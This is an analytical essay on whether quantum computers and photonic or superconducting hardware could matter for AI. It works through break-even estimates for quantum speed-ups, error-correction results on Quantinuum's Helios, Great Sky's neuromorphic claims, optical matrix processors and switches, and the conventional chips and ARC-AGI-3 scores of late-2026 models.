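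They then asked how many operations each step could contain if the quantum computer had to outperform a classical computer within a million seconds, or about 12 days.

| Type of operation | Quadratic speed-up | Cubic | Quartic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 0.2 | 45,800 | 2.8 million |
| 32-bit integer | 0.003 | 1,630 | 130,000 |
| Single-bit logic | 68 | 12.5 million | 712 million |

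A value of 0.2 means that even a step with one floating-point operation takes five times too long, about two months. For integers, the wait is about ten years. The 28-hour figure is about 50 times shorter than the two-month floating-point wait, mainly because it is based on a quantum computer ten times as fast. With a quadratic speed-up, making the quantum computer ten times as fast cuts the wait a hundredfold.

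Hoefler and colleagues concluded that a quadratic speed-up is not enough for a practical advantage, which needs at least a cubic or quartic one. They deliberately favoured the quantum computer by ignoring several of its overheads and assuming that any two logical qubits can interact directly. However, their comparison also assumes that the conventional chip can do the work inside each step in parallel. If it had to do one operation at a time, a quadratic speed-up could still give an advantage with several thousand floating-point operations per step, but they considered that case extremely unrealistic. They listed many current proposals for training machine-learning models among the likely dead ends.

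### Linear algebra and the cost of data

Most of the computation in AI models is matrix multiplication, so an exponential speed-up in linear algebra would help much more than a faster search. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving N linear equations in N unknowns. If the equations have a convenient form, the number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of N rather than with N. The algorithm can be this fast because the amplitudes of 20 qubits can represent a list of a million numbers.

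The trouble is getting the numbers in and out. If the million numbers come from a file, the computer has to read all of them, which takes a million steps however quickly it then solves the equations. The answer is also a set of amplitudes, and each measurement of 20 qubits gives only 20 bits. Reading out all million numbers in the answer requires repeating the calculation at least tens of thousands of times, and in practice far more.

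Hoefler and colleagues estimated that their hypothetical quantum computer could take in data at 1 gigabit a second, and put the conventional chip's rate at 10,000 gigabits a second. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. Reading them all once, as a model may have to for each token, would take the quantum computer about four and a half hours and the chip 1.6 seconds. The quantum computer keeps its exponential speed-up only if it can calculate the input from a short description and the user wants just a summary of the answer.

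Quantum random access memory (QRAM) might help with loading data by letting a computer look up many stored items in superposition. But Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that protecting QRAM from errors takes a lot of conventional processing, often enough to solve the original problem directly.

Some of the apparent exponential advantage of quantum computers came from generous assumptions about data. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm that recommends products to customers exponentially faster than any conventional method then known. Two years later Ewin Tang found a conventional algorithm that was also exponentially faster than the earlier ones. The quantum algorithm assumes that the data are stored in a structure from which it can quickly prepare superpositions. Tang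 noticed that a conventional computer can use the same structure to pick entries at random, favouring large ones, and that a modest sample is enough to make a recommendation. Researchers call this dequantising an algorithm, and have since done it to several others. A smaller quantum advantage may remain, but the break-even calculation shows that such an advantage can be of little practical use.

Other researchers hoped to avoid these problems by training quantum circuits like neural networks. They give the gates adjustable angles, run the circuit, measure how wrong its output is, and change the angles to reduce the error. To know which way to change an angle, they need the slope of the error, and in many circuits the typical slope shrinks exponentially as they add qubits. Researchers call the resulting flat regions barren plateaus.

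Each run gives a random result, so a small slope takes many runs to measure, about 1/g<sup>2</sup> for a slope of size g. If the typical slope with n qubits is 2<sup>−n/2</sup>, measuring one slope with 50 qubits takes about 10<sup>15</sup> runs, or about 360 years at 100,000 runs a second. Some circuits are designed to avoid barren plateaus, but Marco Cerezo and others have argued that the features that keep the slopes large often make the circuits easy to simulate on a conventional computer.

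### A proven saving in memory

Zhao and colleagues make the best recent case for quantum machine learning, and it concerns memory rather than time. They work at the California Institute of Technology, Google Quantum AI and the quantum computing company Oratomic, so some of them have a commercial interest in the subject.

Their method uses one random example at a time to make a small change to the computer's qubits, then discards the example, so the computer never stores the data set. For instance, the data might describe a function f that gives 0 or 1 for each of N inputs. Whenever an example with f(x) = 1 arrives, the computer rotates the amplitude of x by an angle of πN/M, where M is the total number of examples. Each input turns up about M/N times, so these rotations add up to about π, which flips the sign of the amplitude. Grover's algorithm uses the same flip in its second step, but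 here the computer builds it from a stream of ordinary data.

The number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of times an algorithm consults the data this way. This cancels out a quadratic speed-up, but larger speed-ups remain. Zhao and colleagues proved that for some tasks, including sorting items into two classes, the number of qubits a quantum computer needs grows only as a power of log N. A conventional machine that sees the same number of examples needs memory that grows nearly in proportion to N. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

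They also estimated how much memory the method would save on real data. In simulations on conventional computers, fewer than 60 logical qubits were enough to classify film reviews and analyse gene activity in single cells as well as conventional methods that needed 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. Nobody has yet run the full method on a quantum computer.

At four bytes each, 60 million stored numbers take up only about 240 megabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A millionfold saving therefore matters in practice only for problems too large for conventional memory, and for those, loading time becomes the obstacle. A million H100s can store about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> numbers. A quantum computer processing 100,000 examples a second would need more than 6,000 years to process that many. Zhao and colleagues think parallel operation could shorten this a great deal, since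 most of the operations can happen in any order, but they acknowledge that a conventional computer with enough memory may be faster in practice.

Zhao and colleagues write that earlier demonstrations of quantum memory savings didn't cover any natural machine-learning task. Their own tasks are much simpler than training a language model. The classifier in their experiments draws a single flat boundary between two classes, a technique much older than current AI. They expect the approach to extend further, and it may, but for now the results suggest that a quantum computer could be a compact tool for certain kinds of data analysis.

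### The claim that strong AI will be quantum

In 2020 Peter Chapman, then chief executive of the quantum computing company IonQ, said "it's likely Strong AI isn't classical", using another name for human-level AI. He was promoting the kind of machine his company sells, but he gave reasons, which The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* reports from an interview with VentureBeat.

His main reason was that the brain is electrochemical rather than purely electrical. He argued that conventional computers cannot simulate the chemistry within each neuron, and would not be able to even after a million more years of progress in chips. Even if this is true, it matters only if AI has to copy the chemistry, and a similar objection applies to Dettmers's 10<sup>21</sup>. He also mentioned a paper on using quantum computers to infer the meanings of words. Developers have since made great progress on that task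 with conventional chips.

Chapman was more cautious about machine learning, and said he hadn't spent enough time on it to know how well it suited quantum computers. In a later email he suggested that training might become much quicker because quantum computers work on a problem in parallel, while conventional computers work serially. This is close to the misconception that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. It is also wrong about conventional computers, since a graphics processor does thousands of calculations in parallel.

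The better-supported uses of quantum computers are in simulating nature. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising, because a short description of a molecule can lead to a very long calculation. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) gives the example of cooling a quantum system until no small change can lower its energy. A quantum computer can simulate this efficiently, but a conventional one cannot if a widely believed conjecture about quantum speed-ups is true. An AI system on conventional chips could send such problems to a quantum computer and use the results, perhaps to design better materials. That might speed up research, including work on chips, but the AI wouldn't need to run on quantum hardware.

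### Error correction on the Helios machine

Quantum computers make far more errors than conventional ones. A good physical qubit might fail once in a thousand operations, and a useful calculation may need billions of them. Engineers therefore spread the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly check them for errors. The checks must not reveal the information, because measuring it would destroy the superposition.

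A code's distance, d, is a measure of its strength. A code with distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors that occur together, so distance 3 corrects one and distance 7 corrects three. More qubits also mean more chances for something to go wrong, so larger codes help only if the physical error rate p is below some threshold p<sub>th</sub>. Below it, the logical error rate follows roughly

p<sub>L</sub> ∝ (p / p<sub>th</sub>)<sup>(d+1)/2</sup>

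Each time the distance goes up by 2, the logical error rate falls by a factor of p<sub>th</sub>/p. If the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, each increase cuts the logical error rate by a factor of ten.

In October 2026, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues at the company Quantinuum tested this on Helios, a computer whose qubits are electrically charged barium atoms. They report in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* that they stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds of checking and then looked for an error.

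| Distance | Qubits holding the data | Qubits including those for checks | Runs | Failures | Error rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |

They fitted a line to these results and found an average twelvefold improvement per step. The first step improved the error rate about 14-fold and the second seven- or eightfold. The second figure is very uncertain because there were only three failures at distance 7, where the true error rate could easily be from 3 to 9 in a million.

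Part of the improvement came from handling atoms that leave the two energy levels used for 0 and 1. An atom can leak into any of six neighbouring levels and then spread errors to other qubits. The team used laser pulses to push leaked atoms back, which cut the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

Storing information is easier than computing with it. The team also ran random sequences of operations on pairs of logical qubits. Operations failed about 7 times in 10,000 at distance 3 and about 0.7 times in 10,000 at distance 5, compared with 9.5 times in 10,000 without error correction. The team could not test distance 7 because Helios has too few physical qubits to make two logical qubits of that size.

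These operations all belong to the Clifford group, and a conventional computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford operations. To gain an advantage, a quantum computer also needs at least one other kind of operation, which the usual designs supply by preparing qubits in special states called magic states. Lavasani and colleagues say the next steps include preparing these states reliably and interpreting the checks while the computer is running. In this experiment, the team interpreted all the checks afterwards.

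Neural networks running on an H100 interpreted each round of checks in 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, about ten times faster than Helios produces the data, so the interpreting can be quick enough. The ratio implies that each round of checking takes several milliseconds. The break-even calculation assumed 100,000 logical operations a second. If a machine like this managed 1,000, a quadratic speed-up with one operation per step would break even after about 32 years instead of 28 hours.

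### Why counts of logical qubits are hard to compare

Logical qubits vary in quality, so counting them is not enough to judge a machine. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an Infleqtion machine that ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms. Its code has distance 2, so it can detect errors but not correct them. When the computer detects an error, the user has to discard the run and start again. If errors were detected in 5% of steps, only about 1 run in 170 would get through 100 steps. Error detection without correction is useful for short calculations, but not for larger ones that require billions of operations.

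Codes also differ in how many physical qubits they use. In September 2026, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* reported a test on Helios of a code that stores two logical qubits in 20 physical ones. Going from 10 to 20 physical qubits reduced the error rate 4.5-fold. Discarding the 0.4% of runs that looked most doubtful lowered the rate to about 9 in a million per round, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 52 in a million. The test covered only one of the two basic kinds of error, the one more common on Helios.

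The largest claim of late 2026 is also the least well supported. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reported on the news site GCN that a machine with 70 error-corrected logical qubits had finished a calculation that would take supercomputers years. Rojas adds that no supercomputer could check the answer in a reasonable time. If the report is accurate, the result is an important step for the hardware, but a calculation that is hard for a supercomputer isn't necessarily useful for AI. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (June 2025) predicted credible evidence of some quantum advantage within two years, and recommended shared benchmark problems and published data so that others could check the claims.

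### How much larger the machines have to be

The number of operations a quantum computer can run before an error is a better guide to what it can do than its number of qubits. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) groups the possible advantages of quantum computers by this number of operations.

| Quantum operations | What they could allow |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | beating conventional computers at artificial tasks, with answers nobody can verify |
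| 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> | certified random numbers and some simulations of quantum systems |
| 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> | chemistry, materials science, nuclear physics, code-breaking and optimisation |

At 7 errors per 100,000 operations, a pair of logical qubits on Helios could perform about 14,000 operations before an error became likely. That is in the lowest range. Practical chemistry needs at least 10<sup>9</sup> operations, which would require an error rate about 70,000 times lower. Reaching 10<sup>12</sup> operations would require a rate about 70 million times lower.

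Quantinuum expects to reach lower error rates by making its error-correcting codes larger. According to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), the company projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. It plans to offer Apollo, a computer that can run any quantum algorithm with error correction, by 2029. These are the vendor's own projections, and its Helios computer has 98 physical qubits.

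We can check the 30,000 against the October results. The error rate was 5 in a million at distance 7. Six more twelvefold reductions would bring it to about 1.7 in a trillion, and a seventh, at distance 21, would bring it below one in a trillion. At distance d, this code uses (3d<sup>2</sup> + 1)/4 data qubits per logical qubit, which is 271 after six steps and 331 after seven. A hundred logical qubits would need between 27,000 and 33,000 data qubits, close to the company's figure. But if each logical qubit also has its own qubits for checks, as in the experiment, the total nearly doubles to between 54,000 and 66,000. The estimate also assumes that the twelvefold improvement, measured over two steps, will continue for six or seven more in a machine hundreds of times larger.

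Still, the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit has fallen a lot. In 2024 Grabowska and Gunia cited forecasts of at least 1,000, and called it debatable whether error correction could ever work on a large scale. In *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, Hughes (2026) reported for Live Science that the Helios result suggests reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than people had thought. In The Vanguard USA, Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech called the result an impressive technical advance but said it was not yet clear whether errors would stay as rare in more complex operations. Thomas Wong of Creighton University estimated that known useful applications need around 100 logical qubits.

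If Quantinuum keeps to its schedule, quantum computers could become useful to chemists within a few years, but that would not make them useful for training AI. The computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagined has 10,000 logical qubits, 100 times as many as Quantinuum projects. At 300 physical qubits per logical qubit, it would need 3 million physical qubits. It would still have to run for two months before a quadratic speed-up gave it any advantage, even on the simplest floating-point step.

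## Photonic hardware in the laboratory and in data centres

Photonic hardware is closer to everyday use in AI than quantum computers are, though this depends on what the light is used for. Companies already ship equipment that carries data between conventional chips as light. Several groups have built processors that multiply matrices with light and can run small AI models. Brain-like machines that communicate by light exist only as components and small chips.

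All three still need electronics. In an optical link, a modulator turns an electrical signal into pulses of light, a glass fibre carries them, and a detector turns them back into electricity. Silicon chips do all the computing. An optical matrix processor multiplies and adds with light, but electronic circuits store the numbers, convert them to light and back, and carry out the other steps of the AI model. Shainline's networks compute with superconducting circuits, and ordinary transistors help drive the light sources.

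### Why Shainline wants light in a brain-scale network

Suppose each neuron in a network connects to k others at random. A signal can reach k neurons in one step and about k<sup>2</sup> in two, so k must be about the square root of the number of neurons for any neuron to reach any other in about two steps. A million neurons need 1,000 connections each, and 100 million need 10,000. Shainline compares the larger network to the human hippocampus, which has nearly 100 million neurons with 10,000 or more connections each. He thinks short paths matter because intelligence depends on specialised regions combining their results. Distant regions must also exchange signals within one cycle of the brain's slow rhythms, about 200 milliseconds, which he suggests may limit the size of a brain.

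Sending signals over so many electrical wires takes a lot of energy. Charging a wire takes CV<sup>2</sup>/2, where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. Shainline, Buckley and colleagues (2018), in *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons I*, point out that neurons signal at about 70 millivolts and chips at about 1 volt, so a chip needs some 200 times as much energy to charge the same capacitance. The brain's low-voltage signals are slow because ions move slowly. Light is fast and doesn't require charging a wire, but each extra receiver needs more photons.

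Chips save on wiring by sharing it, which causes the congestion Shainline wants to avoid. He cites another group's design that would fit 250 million electronic neurons on a 30-centimetre wafer. With 1,000 connections each, the shared network would limit each neuron to firing ten times a second. Shainline's own design fits only about a million neurons on a wafer, because channels for light take up much more room than wires, but each neuron could fire up to 20 million times a second.

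If the brain's neurons average about ten pulses a second, these figures suggest that a purely electronic network could match the brain's size and typical speed. Shainline puts the human cortex at 10 billion neurons, which would take 40 of the electronic wafers or 10,000 of his. The electronic version would still fall short in some ways, since real neurons fire in faster bursts, many have more than 1,000 connections, and the wafers would have to communicate with each other. The clearest advantage of light is that it could run a brain-like network much faster than a brain.

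### Single photons at 4 kelvin

Shainline chose superconductors so that the network could use very faint light. A room-temperature detector on a chip needs several thousand photons to register a signal, while a superconducting wire near 4 kelvin can detect a single photon. Josephson junctions also work at this temperature, and a current circulating in a superconducting loop can store the strength of a connection without using power. Silicon normally emits light poorly, but at this temperature deliberately introduced defects can make it emit light, so manufacturers might be able to make millions of light sources on each wafer.

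Cooling takes a lot of energy. Even a perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin needs (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 kelvin. Real refrigerators need much more, and Shainline allows for 1,000 joules. He argues that detecting single photons saves enough light to make up for the energy used for cooling.

The light sources were far from good enough in 2020. His group had built a link between a silicon light source and a detector on one chip, with an efficiency of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. He wanted 10<sup>−3</sup> for large systems, which is 2,000 times better. For the power estimate he assumed that the sources would turn 10<sup>−4</sup> of their electrical energy into light:

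1. Each firing neuron sends about 10,000 photons, with a total energy of about 10<sup>−15</sup> joules. Producing them takes about 10<sup>−11</sup> joules of electricity.
2. A wafer of a million neurons uses 1 watt. That pays for about 100,000 pulses per neuron per second, well below the maximum of 20 million.
3. The 10,000 wafers of a cortex-sized system use 10 kilowatts.
4. Cooling multiplies this by 1,000, to 10 megawatts.

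Shainline hoped that such a system, filling a space two metres on a side, would run 30,000 times as fast as a brain. If the light sources were only as efficient as the link his group had measured, the system would need about 2 gigawatts, more than twice the power of Colossus 2.

### Necessary, or only better?

In his 2020 article, Shainline calls shared communication the "primary impediment" to achieving AGI with electrical connections, but he doesn't calculate the minimum speed or number of connections that intelligence requires. He also says that better hardware will not lead to AGI without new theory about how to train these networks and make them intelligent.

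Shainline's language has become stronger since he started a company, Great Sky. In 2026 he called the shift to superconductors and light "necessary" for building much more powerful and efficient AI, rather than for reaching human level. The title of the company's web page, *Intelligence requires its own hardware*, goes further, and the page claims that it "isn't enough to digitally emulate" neurons and synapses. Yet the same page advertises language-model text at a three-hundredth of today's price. This argument is about cost, and it depends on GPUs already producing text worth buying.

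### Great Sky's chips and its projections

Shainline founded Great Sky with three other former researchers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The company launched publicly in March 2026 with $14 million in seed funding, and claimed that its approach can process more than 60 million video frames a second. That month Jones (2026), in *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives*, reported that Great Sky planned to begin delivering chips later in the year. Shainline estimated in 2021 that a competitive product would take five years, so deliveries in 2026 would match his estimate if the chips are competitive.

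By May 2026 the company had sent three chip designs for manufacture. According to Shainline, the first chip classified up to 10 million small images a second, and the second classified more than a million spoken words a minute. The third has 1,008 adjustable parameters. He gives no accuracy or energy figures for any of them. A network with a trillion parameters would have about a billion times as many as the third chip, so the claim about cheap language-model text is a projection, as he acknowledges in his article.

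The energy claims also need explaining. Great Sky says it can analyse a ten-minute video with 192 joules, compared with 870,000 joules on today's hardware. At 30 frames a second, such a video has 18,000 frames, which a machine handling 60 million a second would finish in 0.3 milliseconds. Using 192 joules in that time means drawing 640 kilowatts, but Shainline told Jones that customers could "use less power than a house". The two statements must refer to different machines, or to one that is idle nearly all the time.

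Great Sky hopes to reach about 100 million parameters in roughly three years. That would be a 100,000-fold increase, or a doubling about every two months. Shainline expects a factor of more than 100 to come from finer manufacturing, and much of the rest from joining many chips. After that he wants to put 40 billion parameters on one wafer, and then combine wafers into trillion-parameter systems costing about $30 million.

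Most published laboratory results concern individual components. In *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025), Shainline, Bryce Primavera and Jeff Chiles list working synapses, memory cells, optical links and layered light channels. They planned a first chip with 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, and hoped for large multi-wafer systems within ten years. They called the project a moonshot and conceded that no breakthrough had yet made networks that signal with pulses, as theirs do, a serious rival to ordinary deep learning.

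They estimated that their hardware would use about 400 times less energy per operation than a GPU, even with cooling included. The comparison has two parts:

| | Superconducting network | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit multiplication and addition | 10<sup>−14</sup> J | 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> J |
| Moving one 8-bit number | 9 × 10<sup>−14</sup> J | 4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> J |

The arithmetic takes only 20 times less energy. The factor of 400 comes from assuming that the GPU fetches a number from memory for every operation. If the GPU instead uses each fetched number 300 times, as it can when multiplying large matrices, it needs about 3.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation. The superconducting network's advantage is then between 3-fold and 30-fold, depending on how much communication each of its operations needs.

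The hoped-for speed has risen from 30,000 times that of the brain in 2020 to more than 100,000 times in the 2025 roadmap and a million times in Great Sky's announcement.

### How a processor multiplies with light

Optical matrix processors are more modest and more thoroughly documented. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one with nine inputs and three outputs. A modulator sets the brightness of each input beam in proportion to a number, and a second modulator scales it by one of the network's weights. If the first lets through 50% of the light and the second 40%, 20% remains, which is 0.5 × 0.4. A photodiode collects the beams for each output, and its current gives their sum. Brightness can't be negative, so the system represents negative weights by subtracting the light in a reference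 row.

This takes a single step, however large the matrix, as long as enough light gets through. But the numbers start and finish as digital data, so converters turn them into voltages for the modulators, amplifiers boost the photodiodes' tiny currents, and more converters turn the results back into digits. A conventional processor then applies the nonlinear functions between the network's layers.

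The results are noisy. A single pass had an average error of 19.4%, and averaging four passes reduced it to 10.9%. With averaging, the processor recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test. It correctly classified only 72.0% of 400 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a harder test with ten categories.

The processor also holds only 27 weights at a time, so it must process larger layers in pieces. The last layer of the photograph network has 81,920 weights, which takes more than 3,000 loads. At 62 milliseconds per load, that takes about three minutes, though many images can share each load. Meyer and colleagues say the delay comes from the control electronics, not the optical parts, so better engineering should shorten it.

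### Larger photonic processors

In April 2025 the companies Lightmatter and Lightelligence described much larger processors in *Nature*. Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, review both in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026). Lightmatter's Envise combines four 128 × 128 optical cores with conventional control chips. It groups numbers into blocks that share a scale factor, which helps its analogue circuits approach the precision of digital ones. Running on Envise, the ResNet-18 network kept 97.8% of its normal accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image-classification test without retraining.

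Lightelligence's PACE has a 64 × 64 matrix and takes 3 nanoseconds per multiplication. Liu and colleagues report that it is about 100 times as fast as commercial GPUs at optimisation problems in which many yes-or-no choices affect one another. These problems suit it because each answer feeds into the next calculation, so a short delay matters more than the total amount of arithmetic. The result doesn't imply a similar advantage in training language models, which is a different kind of task.

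Two 2026 chips are smaller. *LightIN* describes a processor for 4 × 4 matrices that can also switch network signals. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a 16 × 16 core that ran the matrix operations of BERT-mini, a small language model that sorted news stories into four categories. The team divided each large matrix into 16 × 16 blocks and ran them in turn.

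| Processor | Matrix size | Precision or accuracy | What it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envise | four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit block format | ResNet, BERT, Atari games |
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 7.61 bits | optimisation problems |
| Lithium niobate core | 16 × 16 | 90.5% on news stories, against 93.0% electronically | BERT-mini |
| Meyer and colleagues | 9 × 3 | 10.9% error after averaging | MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks |
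| LightIN | 4 × 4 | 6.22 bits | image recognition |

The models are tiny by current standards. The version of BERT used on Envise was BERT-tiny, according to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025). The experiments also mostly involve running models, not training them. The lithium niobate team did train a network using the photonic core, but for XOR, a logic problem with two inputs.

### The energy cost of conversion

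Physics World reports that the photonic processor Envise performs 65.5 trillion operations a second with 78 watts of electrical power and only 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.82 trillion operations per joule. (*Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* lists 65.5 trillion per watt in a table, which is about 80 times too high.) The H100, a conventional chip, performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at peak speed, so Envise is less efficient, though by less than a factor of two.

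Meyer and colleagues project that their small processor would perform 0.022 trillion operations per joule once the converters and amplifiers are included, compared with 5.65 trillion 8-bit operations for Nvidia's H200. The H200 figure is a theoretical peak that counts some multiplications by zero that the chip skips, but even half of it would be more than 100 times the small processor's figure.

Larger matrices should make photonic processors more efficient, because an n × n processor does n<sup>2</sup> multiplications at once but needs only about 2n input and output channels. Doubling n therefore roughly doubles the work done per joule. If each channel kept using as much power as in Meyer and colleagues' projection, a processor would need a matrix of about 1,200 × 1,200 to match the H200's efficiency. More efficient converters would reduce the size needed, but light losses and errors make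 large matrices harder to build. Lightmatter's team thinks its design could reach 512 × 512 on a single piece of silicon. That would make it four times as efficient by the same rule, at about 3.3 trillion operations per joule.

Another way to reduce the overhead is to convert less often. Zhou and Dong (2026), in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, describe a choice between enlarging these matrix engines and building networks that stay optical from end to end. Fully optical networks would also have to perform the nonlinear steps in light.

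Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* presents the company's photonic processor as a look at what may come later, and says that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. According to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, the company could show four racks of production hardware for such connections in 2025.

### Optical links in AI data centres

Data centres were using light to carry data long before anyone built these processors. A network switch directs data among servers. Usually, electrical signals cross the switch's circuit board to a removable module at its edge, which converts them to light. Co-packaged optics puts the converters right beside the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path and saves power.

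Nvidia has begun shipping a switch of this kind, the Spectrum-X, which can carry 400 terabits a second, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, TSMC start shipping next-gen CPO switches for AI data centers* reports. That is about the rate at which 15 H100s together can read from their own memories. According to World Journal's *Nvidia乙太網路交換器量產 開啟AI矽光時代*, the first customers are CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle, and Nvidia claims the switch makes networks five times as power-efficient as removable modules do.

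Nvidia describes this as full production, but in July 2026 the market research firm TrendForce found that Nvidia had supplied only some partners and that Broadcom was shipping a similar switch in small numbers (UDN, *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現*). Broadcom's switch uses up to 70% less power than removable modules, and Meta has tested it in its data centres. TrendForce expects large volumes in 2027 and 2028 if suppliers can make enough working optical parts and find enough packaging capacity. DIGITIMES's *What Nvidia and Broadcom's CPO bets reveal about the future of AI* (2026) includes a forecast that the market will grow by 142% a year from 2026 to 2030, which would make it 34 times as large.

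Gilad Shainer, who runs Nvidia's networking business, says in UDN's *研發走向量產！輝達結盟台積電布局CPO交換器 下半年產能點火* that the company uses copper wherever it can because copper is cheap, reliable and needs little power. Copper still connects the processors within a rack, while optical links connect one rack to another.

### What gradual adoption changes

The choice between silicon and photonics is less stark than the argument for new hardware suggests, because engineers are adding optical links to conventional systems wherever they outperform copper. Each addition eases the data-movement limits a little, without requiring a complete optical computer. But the technology takes years to develop. In 2015 a team including Mark Wade, who now runs the optical-link company Ayar Labs and is joining Great Sky's board, published a description of a microprocessor that communicated directly by light. Eleven years later,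 co-packaged switches are only starting to reach customers.

Shainline could reply that his objection still applies to data centres with optical links. A Spectrum-X switch is still part of a shared network, while he wants every neuron to have its own connections. He expects better links to help "only modestly" while the chips remain poorly suited to intelligence. He may be right about power. If the network used a tenth of a data centre's electricity, making it five times as efficient would save only 8% of the total. And because optical switches work at room temperature with ordinary transistors, their success provides little evidence about whether anyone can build a brain-scale machine at 4 kelvin.

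Shainline's company, Great Sky, plans to sell small chips for analysing video first, then use that business to support larger ones. The difficulty is that conventional AI keeps getting cheaper while it does so. The 300-fold saving the company projects on text is relative to leading GPUs through 2027, and it would need much larger machines than the company has now. If prices keep falling at the five- to tenfold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, conventional systems would match that saving in about two and a half to three and a half years, unless Great Sky's machines could use the same software improvements.

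## What AI systems on conventional chips already do

By late 2026, the best AI systems running on conventional chips did some hard intellectual work better than most people could, though they still failed at many ordinary professional tasks. Their success at the hard work suggests that conventional chips do not fall far short of what human-level intelligence needs.

### The chips behind the leading models

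OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at its site in Abilene, Texas, which runs Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 after its largest training run up to then, which used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Huang identifies these GPUs as Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200.

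Google trains on its own TPUs. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists them as the hardware for that model, and Google DeepMind (2026) lists them for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a July model that reasons about physical scenes. In announcing a chip deal with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic (2026) said it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, but did not specify which models used which chips. Semafor's *AWS massive multi-state AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* reports that Claude was running on a million Trainium 2 chips. Most of the chips answered users' requests, and some switched to training in the evenings, when fewer people were using Claude.

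All of these are conventional chips. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer releases, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. They were almost certainly trained on the same kinds of chips, because no known photonic or quantum processor is anywhere near large enough to train them.

We can compare Astra's training with Dettmers's estimate for the brain. A Blackwell chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them peak at about 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, a quarter of his figure for one brain. Even a full year at that peak would total 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, less than a hundredth of what a brain would perform in thirty years at the rate he estimates. Astra learned from text that billions of people had worked to produce, as Dettmers could point out, but people also learn from others' work.

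### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation behind the test paid about 500 members of the public, not chosen for puzzle skill, to play. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. People can solve every game, but the baseline counts only players who finished, which suggests that some did not.

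Astra's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its decisions. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so they fit in the model's memory.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
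|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparison that spread widely at the launch. Sol got that score in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the same harness.

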